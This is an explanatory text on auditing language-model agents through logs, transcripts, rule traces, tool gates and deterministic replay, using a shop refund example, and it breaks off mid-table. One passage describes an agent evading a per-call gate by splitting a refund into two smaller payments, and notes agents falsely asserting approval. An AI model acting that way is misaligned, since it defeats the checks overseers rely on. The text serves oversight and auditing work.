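# Explaining what language-model agents do from logs and sampled transcripts

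## Agents, their records and the questions an explanation answers

A language-model agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model's output requests, and feeds the results back. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search the web. Sometimes an agent does something that a person has to answer for, such as paying out money it should have held back or deleting the wrong file. An investigator then has two kinds of material, logs and transcripts. Ordinary software writes logs as events happen, and some logs name the fixed rule that allowed or blocked an action. Transcripts contain the model's input and output text, and the output depends partly on chance.

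*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. It distinguishes auditing from accountability, the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and from auditability, the system property that makes accountability possible. An investigator can reconstruct an agent's behaviour without error and still not know why the agent acted, because "why" has several meanings that call for different evidence.

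### How an agent runs

A shop might have a policy of escalating refunds above $200 to a member of staff. A customer whose account is marked "priority customer" asks for $340. If the agent is rule-based, a programmer has written the policy as a condition on the amount, and the agent escalates the request. A language-model agent receives the policy as a sentence in its instructions, also reads the account note, and pays the refund without escalating.

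The payment comes about in steps, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. Software converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. From the tokens the model computes a score z for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

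p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it.

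The model's finished output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a payment tool with the amount set to 340. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request, runs the payment code, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the model's output at step three is part of its input at step four. The loop ends when an output contains no tool request.

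The harness and the tools are ordinary code, and the numbers the model learned in training do not change during a run (one complete execution of the agent on a task). Chance enters when each token is drawn, and it accumulates because each drawn token becomes input to everything after it. The environment can also vary between runs. For example, a web page may load slowly, or a database may have changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines both decoding (the drawing of tokens) and the environment as possible reasons an agent succeeds at a task once and fails the next time.

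The designer decides where the fixed part ends. If the shop had put the $200 limit in the payment tool's code, the customer could not have received $340 without a member of staff stepping in, however many times the model requested it. Because the limit is in the prompt, it only changes how likely the model is to request more than $200.

In a real run, the choice between paying and escalating is spread over many tokens, some written well before the tool request. For the refund example, we can treat it as a single random draw with assumed probabilities. The agent pays 40% of the time when the account has the note, and 30% of the time when the note is missing and everything else is the same. Otherwise it escalates. These percentages describe the agent's outcome distribution, which is how often each outcome occurs when the same agent runs many times from the same point.

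*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. It measures consistency of outcome separately from consistency of trajectory, the path the agent takes. Two runs of the refund agent might both issue a refund, one after looking up the order history and the other immediately. The paper points out that such variation also complicates compliance auditing. An auditor who has checked one path to a refund would still need to check the other.

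### What the records hold

An ordinary log of a model call may contain none of the text the model read or wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project for monitoring software, lists what the record of a call should contain. The name of the operation and the provider are mandatory. The model's name, the type of any error and the random seed should be included where they apply, and the temperature and token counts are recommended. The chat history, the model's output, its instructions and the definitions of its tools are opt-in, and the standard warns that the first three may contain sensitive information. An investigator with only the default fields could learn that a certain model produced 180 tokens at a certain temperature, but could not read them.

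A rule log also records the fixed rule that produced or permitted an action, and the inputs to that rule. For the rule-based refund agent, this is the single line "amount 340, limit 200, escalate". For the language-model agent, the corresponding line might record that the agent had permission to use the payment tool. That line would be accurate but nearly useless for explaining why the model asked for the payment, because no rule in the system determined that it would.

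The transcript is the full text of one run, including the instructions, tool requests and results. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use traces that also include timestamps and call identifiers. Before analysing the text, they separate what the agent wrote from what the environment returned. This matters in the refund case because "priority customer" is a fact about the account if it appears in a database result, but only a claim if the agent wrote it.

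A transcript omits the outputs the model could have sampled instead, and their probabilities unless someone saved them. It may also have gaps. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The model then works from that list, so an investigator needs both the original history and a copy of what replaced it. Many investigators will have neither. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths or intermediate states, but they base this on two papers from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

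Investigators often cannot get a commercial model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, though this would seem to be the record they most want. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models the field is empty unless they ask for it. The full text travels back and forth in encrypted form. Codex handles reasoning in much the same way, with a summary beside an encrypted block. So a person who reads "the agent's reasoning" in a transcript is often reading another model's paraphrase, and even the original reasoning may not match what drove the decision.

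"Sampled transcript" has two meanings. When Bolin writes of sampling the model, he means the random draw of tokens, and in that sense every transcript is a sample, one of many the model could have produced. OpenTelemetry uses "sampling decisions" to mean choosing which records to keep, because monitoring software often keeps only a portion of them. A reviewer who pulls two hundred conversations from an archive is sampling in this second sense. The reviewer can learn about the $340 request by running it a hundred times, whereas reading a hundred archived refund conversations gives information about the shop's traffic, with its different customers and amounts, and may not include a single case like this one.

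### Four questions in one "why"

The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions that users ask when an agent gives them a result: why they got it, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. This division suits a customer, but the first question is too broad for an investigator, who could want any of four things when asking "why did it pay?"

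| Question | In the refund case | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which tool ran, for what amount, under which permission | Log, rule log, transcript |
| What in this run led to the action? | Whether the note, the customer's wording or an earlier step made the difference to this payment | Transcript and chain of thought, as sources of candidates to test |
| How likely was the action, and what changes that likelihood? | 40% with the note, 30% without it | Many runs from the same point; one transcript is one observation |
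| How did training produce the tendency? | Why this model ever treats a note as grounds for an exception | Training data and comparisons between models; a log only identifies the model |

Logs are most useful for establishing what happened. They are also enough to explain the rule-based agent completely, because the rule that fired led to the action, and the likelihood of escalation is 100% for any amount above the limit. When a model makes the choice, an answer to one of the four questions may not answer the others.

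One transcript is very weak evidence of how likely an agent is to act as it did. An agent that makes a payment in one run might pay nearly every time or only one time in five, and a reader can't tell which from the text of the run, however fluent the reasoning. Knowing the likelihoods doesn't settle what led to this payment either. Across many runs, the note raises the payment rate from 30% to 40%. But the agent pays 30% of the time with no note on the account, so the note may have had no effect on this particular payment.

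An agent's behavior also depends on its training, which took place before the logs begin. Anthropic, describing its own product, says its models call certain standard tools, such as the one for shell commands, more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because the models were trained on thousands of successful runs with exactly those tool definitions. If an agent uses the standard file editor instead of a company's own, the transcript will show the choice and perhaps a plausible reason for it, but not the training runs that made the choice likely.

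### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

The best-known methods for explaining machine-learning systems were developed to explain single predictions. SHAP, one of the most common, scores each input feature by measuring how much the output changes when that feature is added to a subset of the others, and averaging over the subsets; n features have 2ⁿ subsets. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one input. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) represent what these methods explain as y = f(x), with one input and one output. They represent an agent's behaviour as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), in which each state is followed by an action and an observation of the result. The question then becomes why the agent took a particular action at that point, given the alternatives available in that state.

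The researchers first tried the older methods on the kind of task they were designed for, using classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. As expected, the word "software" pushed predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away. When the researchers perturbed the inputs, the ranking of important words changed less for a simple word-frequency model (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) than for a small neural network (0.61).

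Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot carry over to agents because the subsets it compares must be meaningful. An agent without its perception module, or without the part that runs tools, simply fails, so one cannot measure how much worse it performs. This is right about the parts of a system, but it does not apply to the words in a prompt. Deleting "priority customer" and recomputing the probability of a payment gives a meaningful result. Chaduvula and colleagues accordingly accept that SHAP or LIME can be informative at a single step, provided the investigator also has the set of tools the agent could have used, the state it was in, and a way to combine the step-by-step results into an account of the run.

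That last condition is the hard one to meet, because the agent's own output goes back into its prompt. A method that scores the words of the final prompt may well single out a sentence the agent wrote three steps earlier, such as a remark that an exception applies, and that remark then needs explaining too. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a hypothetical example, in which a misperception at step t constrains the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and leads to a visible failure at t+7. Nothing in the example is unusual, and an analysis of step t+7 alone could find every decision there reasonable.

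Chaduvula and colleagues used a method designed for whole runs. They ran an agent built on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark. A second model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing the outcome and marked six kinds of fault. The most notable was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's picture of the situation drifts from the facts. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time and runs without it 73.5%, which is the 49% relative drop reported in the paper's abstract.

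The data do not establish the abstract's claim that the fault "reduces" success. The evidence is mainly correlational, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges, so a difficult task could cause both the fault and the failure. The samples are also small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's overall results for the same benchmark list 22 failures and 28 successes, and it does not explain the mismatch. With six faults compared over fifty runs, one could appear strongly linked to failure by chance.

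In the same paper, the researchers also tested SHAP, one of the older methods. They reduced each run to its six fault marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. This produced a sensible ranking of which faults mattered across the fifty runs, but it could not locate the step where any particular run went wrong, because the six marks did not record the steps.

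Vineis and colleagues focus more on the single run. They split the user's goal into separate requirements and, at each step, record three things about each one: whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether anything the environment returned supports it. Four of the eight possible combinations are mismatches. Suppose the list also includes the shop's policy that a member of staff must approve any refund above $200. By paying, the agent treats this requirement as settled, but nothing in the trace shows that staff approved the refund, so the method flags that step. The flag shows an investigator exactly where to look, but it would be the same whether the note caused the agent to pay or the agent would have paid on that draw anyway.

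## Explanations read from a log of rules

The shop's rule-based agent escalated the $340 request because the amount was above $200, and anyone who doubts this can run the same rule on the same amount. Programmers have written software that uses its rules to explain its decisions since the 1970s. The early systems worked well, but researchers who tried to use them to teach students soon ran into questions they could not answer from the rules.

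### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes about 200 rules, which medical experts supplied. Each rule has a premise, a conclusion and a certainty factor, which is a number for how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. One rule, with a certainty factor of 0.7, concludes that an organism is Bacteroides if the infection is in the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut.

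The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects every rule that concludes anything about identity and evaluates each rule's premise. If it cannot yet settle a condition in a premise, it makes that condition a new goal and tries the rules for it. If those rules give no answer, it prompts the doctor for one. A premise with several conditions is as certain as its least certain condition, and the program multiplies that value by the rule's certainty factor to get the certainty of the conclusion. For example, if the least certain condition is at 0.5 and the factor is 0.7, the conclusion is at 0.35.

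As it runs, MYCIN builds a tree of its goals, with the rules it tried for each goal and the condition that failed when a rule did not apply. The doctor can explore this tree with two commands. WHY moves up the tree, from a question to the rule that uses the answer and the goal that rule was tried for. HOW moves down, from a conclusion to the rules or answers that established it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (a result from a dye test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen.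 If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. A second WHY brings up the rule one level above, Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW to ask where the oxygen result came from, and the program displays Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the dye test, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

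MYCIN can also explain why it did not do something. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a user asks why the program never considered streptococcus. MYCIN cites a rule that could have reached that conclusion and explains that the rule did not apply because the organism was not round.

Often several rules apply at once, so the program needs a policy for handling them, called conflict resolution. MYCIN mostly uses every relevant rule and combines the results, but it also has some rules that can reorder the relevant rules or drop some of them. A full explanation of a rule-based decision therefore includes the inputs, the rule they satisfied, the conflict resolution that let this rule take effect, and the action.

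### "Why?" questions for agent programs

Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, defines an explanation more precisely. His agents contain no language model. They follow plans that a programmer has written in the language AgentSpeak. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. When several plans apply, the program tries them in the order listed until one succeeds. An explanation of an action is an earlier point in the run where a different choice would have prevented the action. Most actions have many such points, so his tool reports the most recent one and lets the programmer ask again from there.

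He demonstrates the tool on a simulated agent that must deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block, in that order. The agent delivers the first two and picks up a blue one. Then it goes to a second blue block and tries to pick that up, but fails because it is already holding one.

The programmer asks why the agent attempted the pick-up. The tool reports that the plan for fetching a block applied, because the second block was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding that block. The programmer asks why the agent did not go to the drop zone instead, and learns that it did so later. The programmer then asks how long the plan's condition had been true, and the tool reports that it had been true since the agent put down the yellow block. Finally, the programmer asks about one part of the condition, that the agent was not holding the second block, and the tool reports that this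 had been true since the run began. That looks odd to the programmer, who then sees the mistake. The condition should check whether the agent is holding any block, but it only checks for the one the agent is about to fetch.

The agent had followed its plans perfectly, and the fault was in what a person had written. Winikoff had not yet tested the tool on users, but he expected substantial benefits because the Whyline, an earlier tool for ordinary programs, had cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one evaluation.

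### Replaying the refund rules

The shop's rule-based agent is simple enough to work through in full. Suppose it has two rules:

```
R1   if the amount is above 200, escalate
R2   if the customer has paid for the order, pay the refund
If both conditions hold, use the rule that comes first.
```

For the $340 request, the program writes this line to its log:

```
rules version 7 | amount 340 | order paid: yes | conditions met: R1, R2 | used: R1 | escalate
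```

To replay the decision, an investigator loads version 7 of the rules and enters the two inputs. Since 340 is more than 200, R1's condition holds. The customer has paid for the order, so R2's condition holds too. R1 comes first, so the program escalates, and it will do so on every replay.

The investigator can also work out what would have changed the result. For a paid order, the program pays amounts up to $200 and escalates anything higher, so the smallest change that would have turned the $340 escalation into a payment is a reduction of $140. Changing whether the customer had paid would have made no difference, because R1 applies either way. The "priority customer" note could not have mattered either, because neither rule uses it.

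The order of the rules matters as much as their content. If R2 came first, the same inputs would produce a payment. A log that recorded only "amount 340, limit 200, escalate" would be enough to explain the decision of an agent with a single rule, but with two rules it would omit part of the reason.

An explanation like this is exact if nobody has altered the log and three conditions hold. First, the rule must have caused the action. If the shop has a separate nightly job that escalates every request from a new account, for example, the log could list R1 even though the nightly job did the escalating. Second, the log must contain every input the rules used. If R2 used an order record from a database and the log did not keep that record, a replay would use whatever the database holds today. Third, the shop must have kept the version of the rules that was in force. If a manager has since raised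 the limit to $400, a replay with the current rules produces a payment, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent had malfunctioned.

### What a trace of rules omits

MYCIN's explanations depended on the assumption that displaying a rule, or part of the path through the rules, reasonably explains what the program did. Davis and colleagues stated this assumption openly and admitted that it would be difficult to prove. In its favour, they argued that the rules came from experts who were trying to write down their own reasoning, so other doctors should find them easy to follow.

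Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes using MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. The reason is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contains neither fact and works well without them. A student who knows only the rule cannot tell when to break it, such as when a dangerous infection matters more than damage to the teeth.

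The order of the checks can also have reasons that the rules don't record. One rule checks whether the infection is meningitis before it checks whether the cause is bacterial. The person who wrote it had a strategy in mind, but MYCIN has no record of the strategy and cannot explain the order. Sometimes the order has no such reason. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may consider alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543.

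Some conditions in a rule serve only to prevent needless questions and are not evidence. Clancey cites a rule that applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition so that the program would not ask whether a child is one. In a printout of the rule, the age condition looks like a medical finding.

The same gap appeared in a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a 1979 trial in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked Swartout questions as they went. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which a printout of the code could show. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to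 have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout's solution was to record the reasons while the program was being built. His program XPLAIN writes the dosing program by starting from general goals and refining them using two bodies of knowledge, one of medical facts and one of methods for treating patients. It records each refinement, so it can later trace a line of the dosing program back to the fact and the method behind it. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program this way. Someone has to write down the facts and methods first, and XPLAIN's justifications are limited to what that person wrote. For the refund limit, a sentence stored with version 7 about why the shop chose $200 would provide much of the same benefit with far less effort, as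 long as someone kept it up to date.

A rule's effect also depends on the other rules. Scott and colleagues show MYCIN explaining its conclusion that an organism is E. coli. The user had suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised that to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. No single rule produced the conclusion, so the explanation has to list all three.

Interactions between rules can also make a counterfactual wrong. Suppose the shop inserts a rule between R1 and R2 that escalates any request from an account less than 30 days old, and the customer's account is 12 days old. R1 still appears in the log, because it comes first. But cutting the request to $200 no longer leads to a payment, because the new rule would escalate it. An investigator who only read the threshold from R1 would wrongly predict a payment. Checking the counterfactual means changing the input and running the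 whole set of rules again, which is easy for three rules and one customer but takes more care with hundreds.

Finally, the rules may be sound but the inputs false. If the doctor mistyped the result of the dye test, MYCIN's HOW command would accurately trace the wrong diagnosis back to what the doctor had entered. Newer systems still have this problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies explicit logical rules to the tools that agents use, warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still lead to an incorrect decision.

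### Fixed checks in front of a language model

Many designers now combine the two kinds of system, so that a language model proposes an action and a fixed check decides whether the harness carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations and changes, but the tools carry out any correctly formed request. An agent could cancel a ticket against the policy without triggering an error, and an ordinary log would show a successful tool call. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of the failures were of this silent kind.

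The researchers put four checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools that change data. A gate reads the tool's name and arguments and the current state of the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments make ineligible. Another blocks changes to the number of passengers. A third checks baggage, and the last blocks changes to any record the agent has not yet read. The gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection blocks the call. The model then receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try something else.

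With the gates, success rose from 29.6% of 250 runs to 42.0%. In a second set of 750 runs per condition, with different random seeds, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers also tried the gates with gpt-5.2, a stronger model, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They treat that result as suggestive only, because they ran each task five times and did not repeat the experiment. The stronger model still proposed forbidden changes, and the gates intervened in 43 of its 250 runs.

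A gate's decision can be explained exactly if the log keeps the database fields that the gate read, along with the tool's name and arguments. The fields are needed because the reservation may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

An exact explanation can still describe a bad decision. Reddy and colleagues audited each gate and found that the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Another gate had a precision of 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its rejections were mistaken. A log could still correctly record the rule and inputs behind each mistaken rejection.

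An "allowed" entry gives an investigator less information than a rejection. It means only that none of the four gates rejected the call, and the policy may well contain rules that no gate covers. The researchers also chose to let a call through when a gate crashed, so an "allowed" entry can be the result of a crash. Their harness records the error, but in a log without that detail, a crash would look like approval.

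A gate on the shop's payment tool would reject the language-model agent's request for $340 and give a reason. The agent could then request two payments of $170, and a gate that checks one call at a time would allow both because each is below the limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates policies that depend only on the current call from policies that depend on earlier events, including how recently they happened. To catch the split refund, the shop needs the second kind, such as a limit on the total paid to one customer in a day. The log then has to include the earlier payments as inputs, or nobody can replay the decision.

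These systems also have to resolve conflicts between rules. *Agentao* (2026), a harness for agents, combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the run, the user's own rules, preset modes and defaults for each tool to determine whether to allow a call, deny it or ask a person. An investigator needs to know which of these layers determined the outcome. If a person approved the call, the rules explain why the software asked for approval, but the person has to explain why they gave it.

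Some checks also depend on a model's judgement. In *ActGov* (2026), the final decision comes from fixed rules, but a language model supplies some of the facts they use, such as where a value in the request came from. A shop might similarly allow refunds above $200 for dangerous products and have a model decide whether a customer's message describes one. The log would read "dangerous product: yes, pay." The step from "yes" to "pay" would follow an exact rule, but the "yes" would be the model's interpretation of the message, which could be wrong.

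*NOMOS* (2026) keeps the model out of this step. It turns a written policy into gates in advance, and when the agent runs, the gates accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. This would stop the refund agent from simply asserting that staff had approved a payment, though a customer could still lie. The paper also compares its gates with PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change to the data. The paper's own reimplementation of PolicyGuard lengthened the average simulation by 74% and made 347 model calls over 250 simulations, whereas a fixed gate takes microseconds and makes no model calls. A model's verdict is also no easier to explain than the action it was checking.

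None of these logs shows why the model proposed the action. The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* read messages, tool calls and results, and the paper states that they neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. If a gate stops the $340 payment, its log fully explains the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the agent requested the payment because of the priority note, the customer's wording or an unlucky draw in sampling.

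In the airline experiment, gpt-4o-mini without gates succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but only 8% of the tasks succeeded in all five attempts. The two figures would have been equal if the agent had handled each task the same way every time. Outcomes varied between attempts at the same task even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0 for both the agent and the model that played the customer, which should leave very little randomness.

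## Replaying a decision that involved chance

Those airline runs varied even at temperature 0, a setting at which the software picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Identical prompts at this setting produce different outputs both on commercial services and on machines that a company runs itself. An investigator who wants to replay the $340 payment needs to know what causes this variation and whether a successful replay would explain anything.

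### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Every token's score depends on a huge number of rounded additions.

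The calculations that turn a prompt into scores typically contain no step whose result depends on which of the chip's parallel cores finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives the same result every time, down to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, therefore rejects many engineers' explanation that results vary because the cores can finish in an unpredictable order.

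He's explanation is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the batch size varies with traffic. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. One core may add up an entire sum when the batch is large, but when it is small, several cores share the sum and then combine their partial totals, which changes the rounding. The effect on the scores is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and all the later text then builds on a different token. Even at temperature 0, whether the refund agent pays could depend on how busy the server was at that moment.

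To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

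Batching can change a model's answer as well as its wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the server's load changed a model's answer to 33 of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%. Agents call their models many times per run, and if each call in a 20-call run had an independent 2.5% chance of changing, about 40% of runs would contain at least one change. This is only a rough guide, because agent calls may be more or less sensitive to load than maths problems.

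Xin and colleagues describe another source of variation that can affect replay. A server groups its additions differently when it processes 150 tokens of existing text at once than when it processes 100 and generates the next 50 one at a time. If an investigator pastes the refund transcript, up to the moment before the payment, into a new prompt, the server processes the model's earlier output as part of one block, although the model originally generated it token by token. The scores for the next token may therefore differ slightly from those in the original run, even if nobody else is using the machine.

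### What seeds and serving systems offer

Most agents run above temperature 0, so the software draws tokens at random, using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers, but it doesn't fix the token probabilities. *CoRun* (2026) reports that a model can produce different outputs for the same prompt even when users fix both the seed and the sampling settings.

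Commercial services have never promised more than approximate repetition. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, offered "(mostly) consistent outputs" and a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI changes its systems. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, describes its seed setting as a best effort without a guarantee. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the older interface marks the setting as deprecated and the newer one lacks it. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting either. An investigator may therefore have no way to make two calls to a hosted model match.

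A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has better options. The simplest is to process one request at a time with a fixed seed, which *Causal Agent Replay* found sufficient for exact replay on a local model. For shared servers, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that makes outputs independent of the batch, even at temperature 0.7 with a seed. The mode is still in beta, but the developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families, including Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode. Its documentation says a seed takes effect even with that mode off, so a seed in a log does not show that the run was repeatable.

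Batch invariance makes a server slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%. Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on big models spread over several chips. SGLang's batch-invariant mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The three tests used different models and workloads, so a company would have to measure the slowdown on its own traffic.

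These penalties may not last. The deterministic modes use one cautious kernel for each operation, whereas Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. In their own tests, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Other designs protect only the requests that need it. *BlockLock* (2026) does this by fixing the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42, which generates text quickly, checks it and redoes any part that fails, so the extra computation depends on how much of the traffic needs protection. The shop could protect only refund requests above $200.

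### What the log must contain

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything that can affect it:

```
output = F(prompt, seed; model, deployment, fixed settings; batch)
```

The deployment includes the serving program, the type of chip and how the model is divided among chips. The fixed settings are the values their method holds constant. If the system is batch-invariant, the last input has no effect. That makes logging practical, because an exact replay of one refund decision then doesn't require a record of what other customers were sending to the server at the same moment.

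The formula covers a single call. To replay a whole agent run, the shop would have to keep:

- the exact prompt for every call, including any shortened history that the harness substituted for the original
- the model's weights or a precise version, since a provider can change what runs behind a name
- the version of the serving software, the hardware and whether the deterministic mode was on
- the seed, the temperature and any other sampling settings, as the harness sent them
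- the tool definitions, the code that turns the model's text into tool calls, and the rule for when the loop stops
- every tool result, including errors.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) has a similar list. It recommends recording both the sampling settings the operator requested and the settings the harness sent to the provider.

As with the rule-based agent, a replay without the saved tool results would use today's data, which may no longer include the "priority customer" note. A live payment tool could also send the customer another $340. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore distinguishes a live rerun, which calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, which supplies saved or simulated responses. A controlled replay needs a rule for handling calls that are not in the record.

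Even a full record may not be enough to reproduce a run. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, defines exact replay as rerunning the agent with the same weights, software, data and environment, and notes that the output may still differ if the original run was not deterministic. A second paper about the recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), does not claim exact replay for hosted models. It treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment, because the provider may have changed the model by then.

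Some tools avoid the problem by playing back the model's recorded answers instead of generating new ones. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six recorded failures without any model calls and got identical results in 20 repetitions, though their benchmark used simulated models. They use replay mainly to test repairs. A programmer plays back some steps, runs the others with new code and sees whether the failure recurs. For example, the shop could play back the agent's request for $340 to check that a new gate blocks it.

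A recording plays back the same way every time, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the model was to make that request. It also can't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each saved answer by a code calculated from the whole request. If an investigator deletes the note, the code changes and the system has no saved answer to play.

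### Recording the chance itself

To ask what the agent would have done without the note, an investigator needs a way to change the prompt and keep the luck of the draw. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently proposed the same method. Both groups separate the model's probabilities from the randomness by using a known mathematical result, the Gumbel-max trick:

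chosen token = the token i with the largest value of log p(i) + g(i)

Here p(i) is the token's probability and g(i) is random noise that the software draws separately for each token. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, and the software can generate it by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). Under this rule each token is chosen with exactly its probability p(i), so the model's behaviour over many runs stays the same. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the prompt and the noise together determine the output.

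We can treat the refund decision as a single draw again, with the same probabilities as before: 0.6 for escalating and 0.4 for paying with the note, and 0.7 and 0.3 without it. Suppose the noise in the actual run was 0.2 for escalating and 0.9 for paying:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 | log 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16 |
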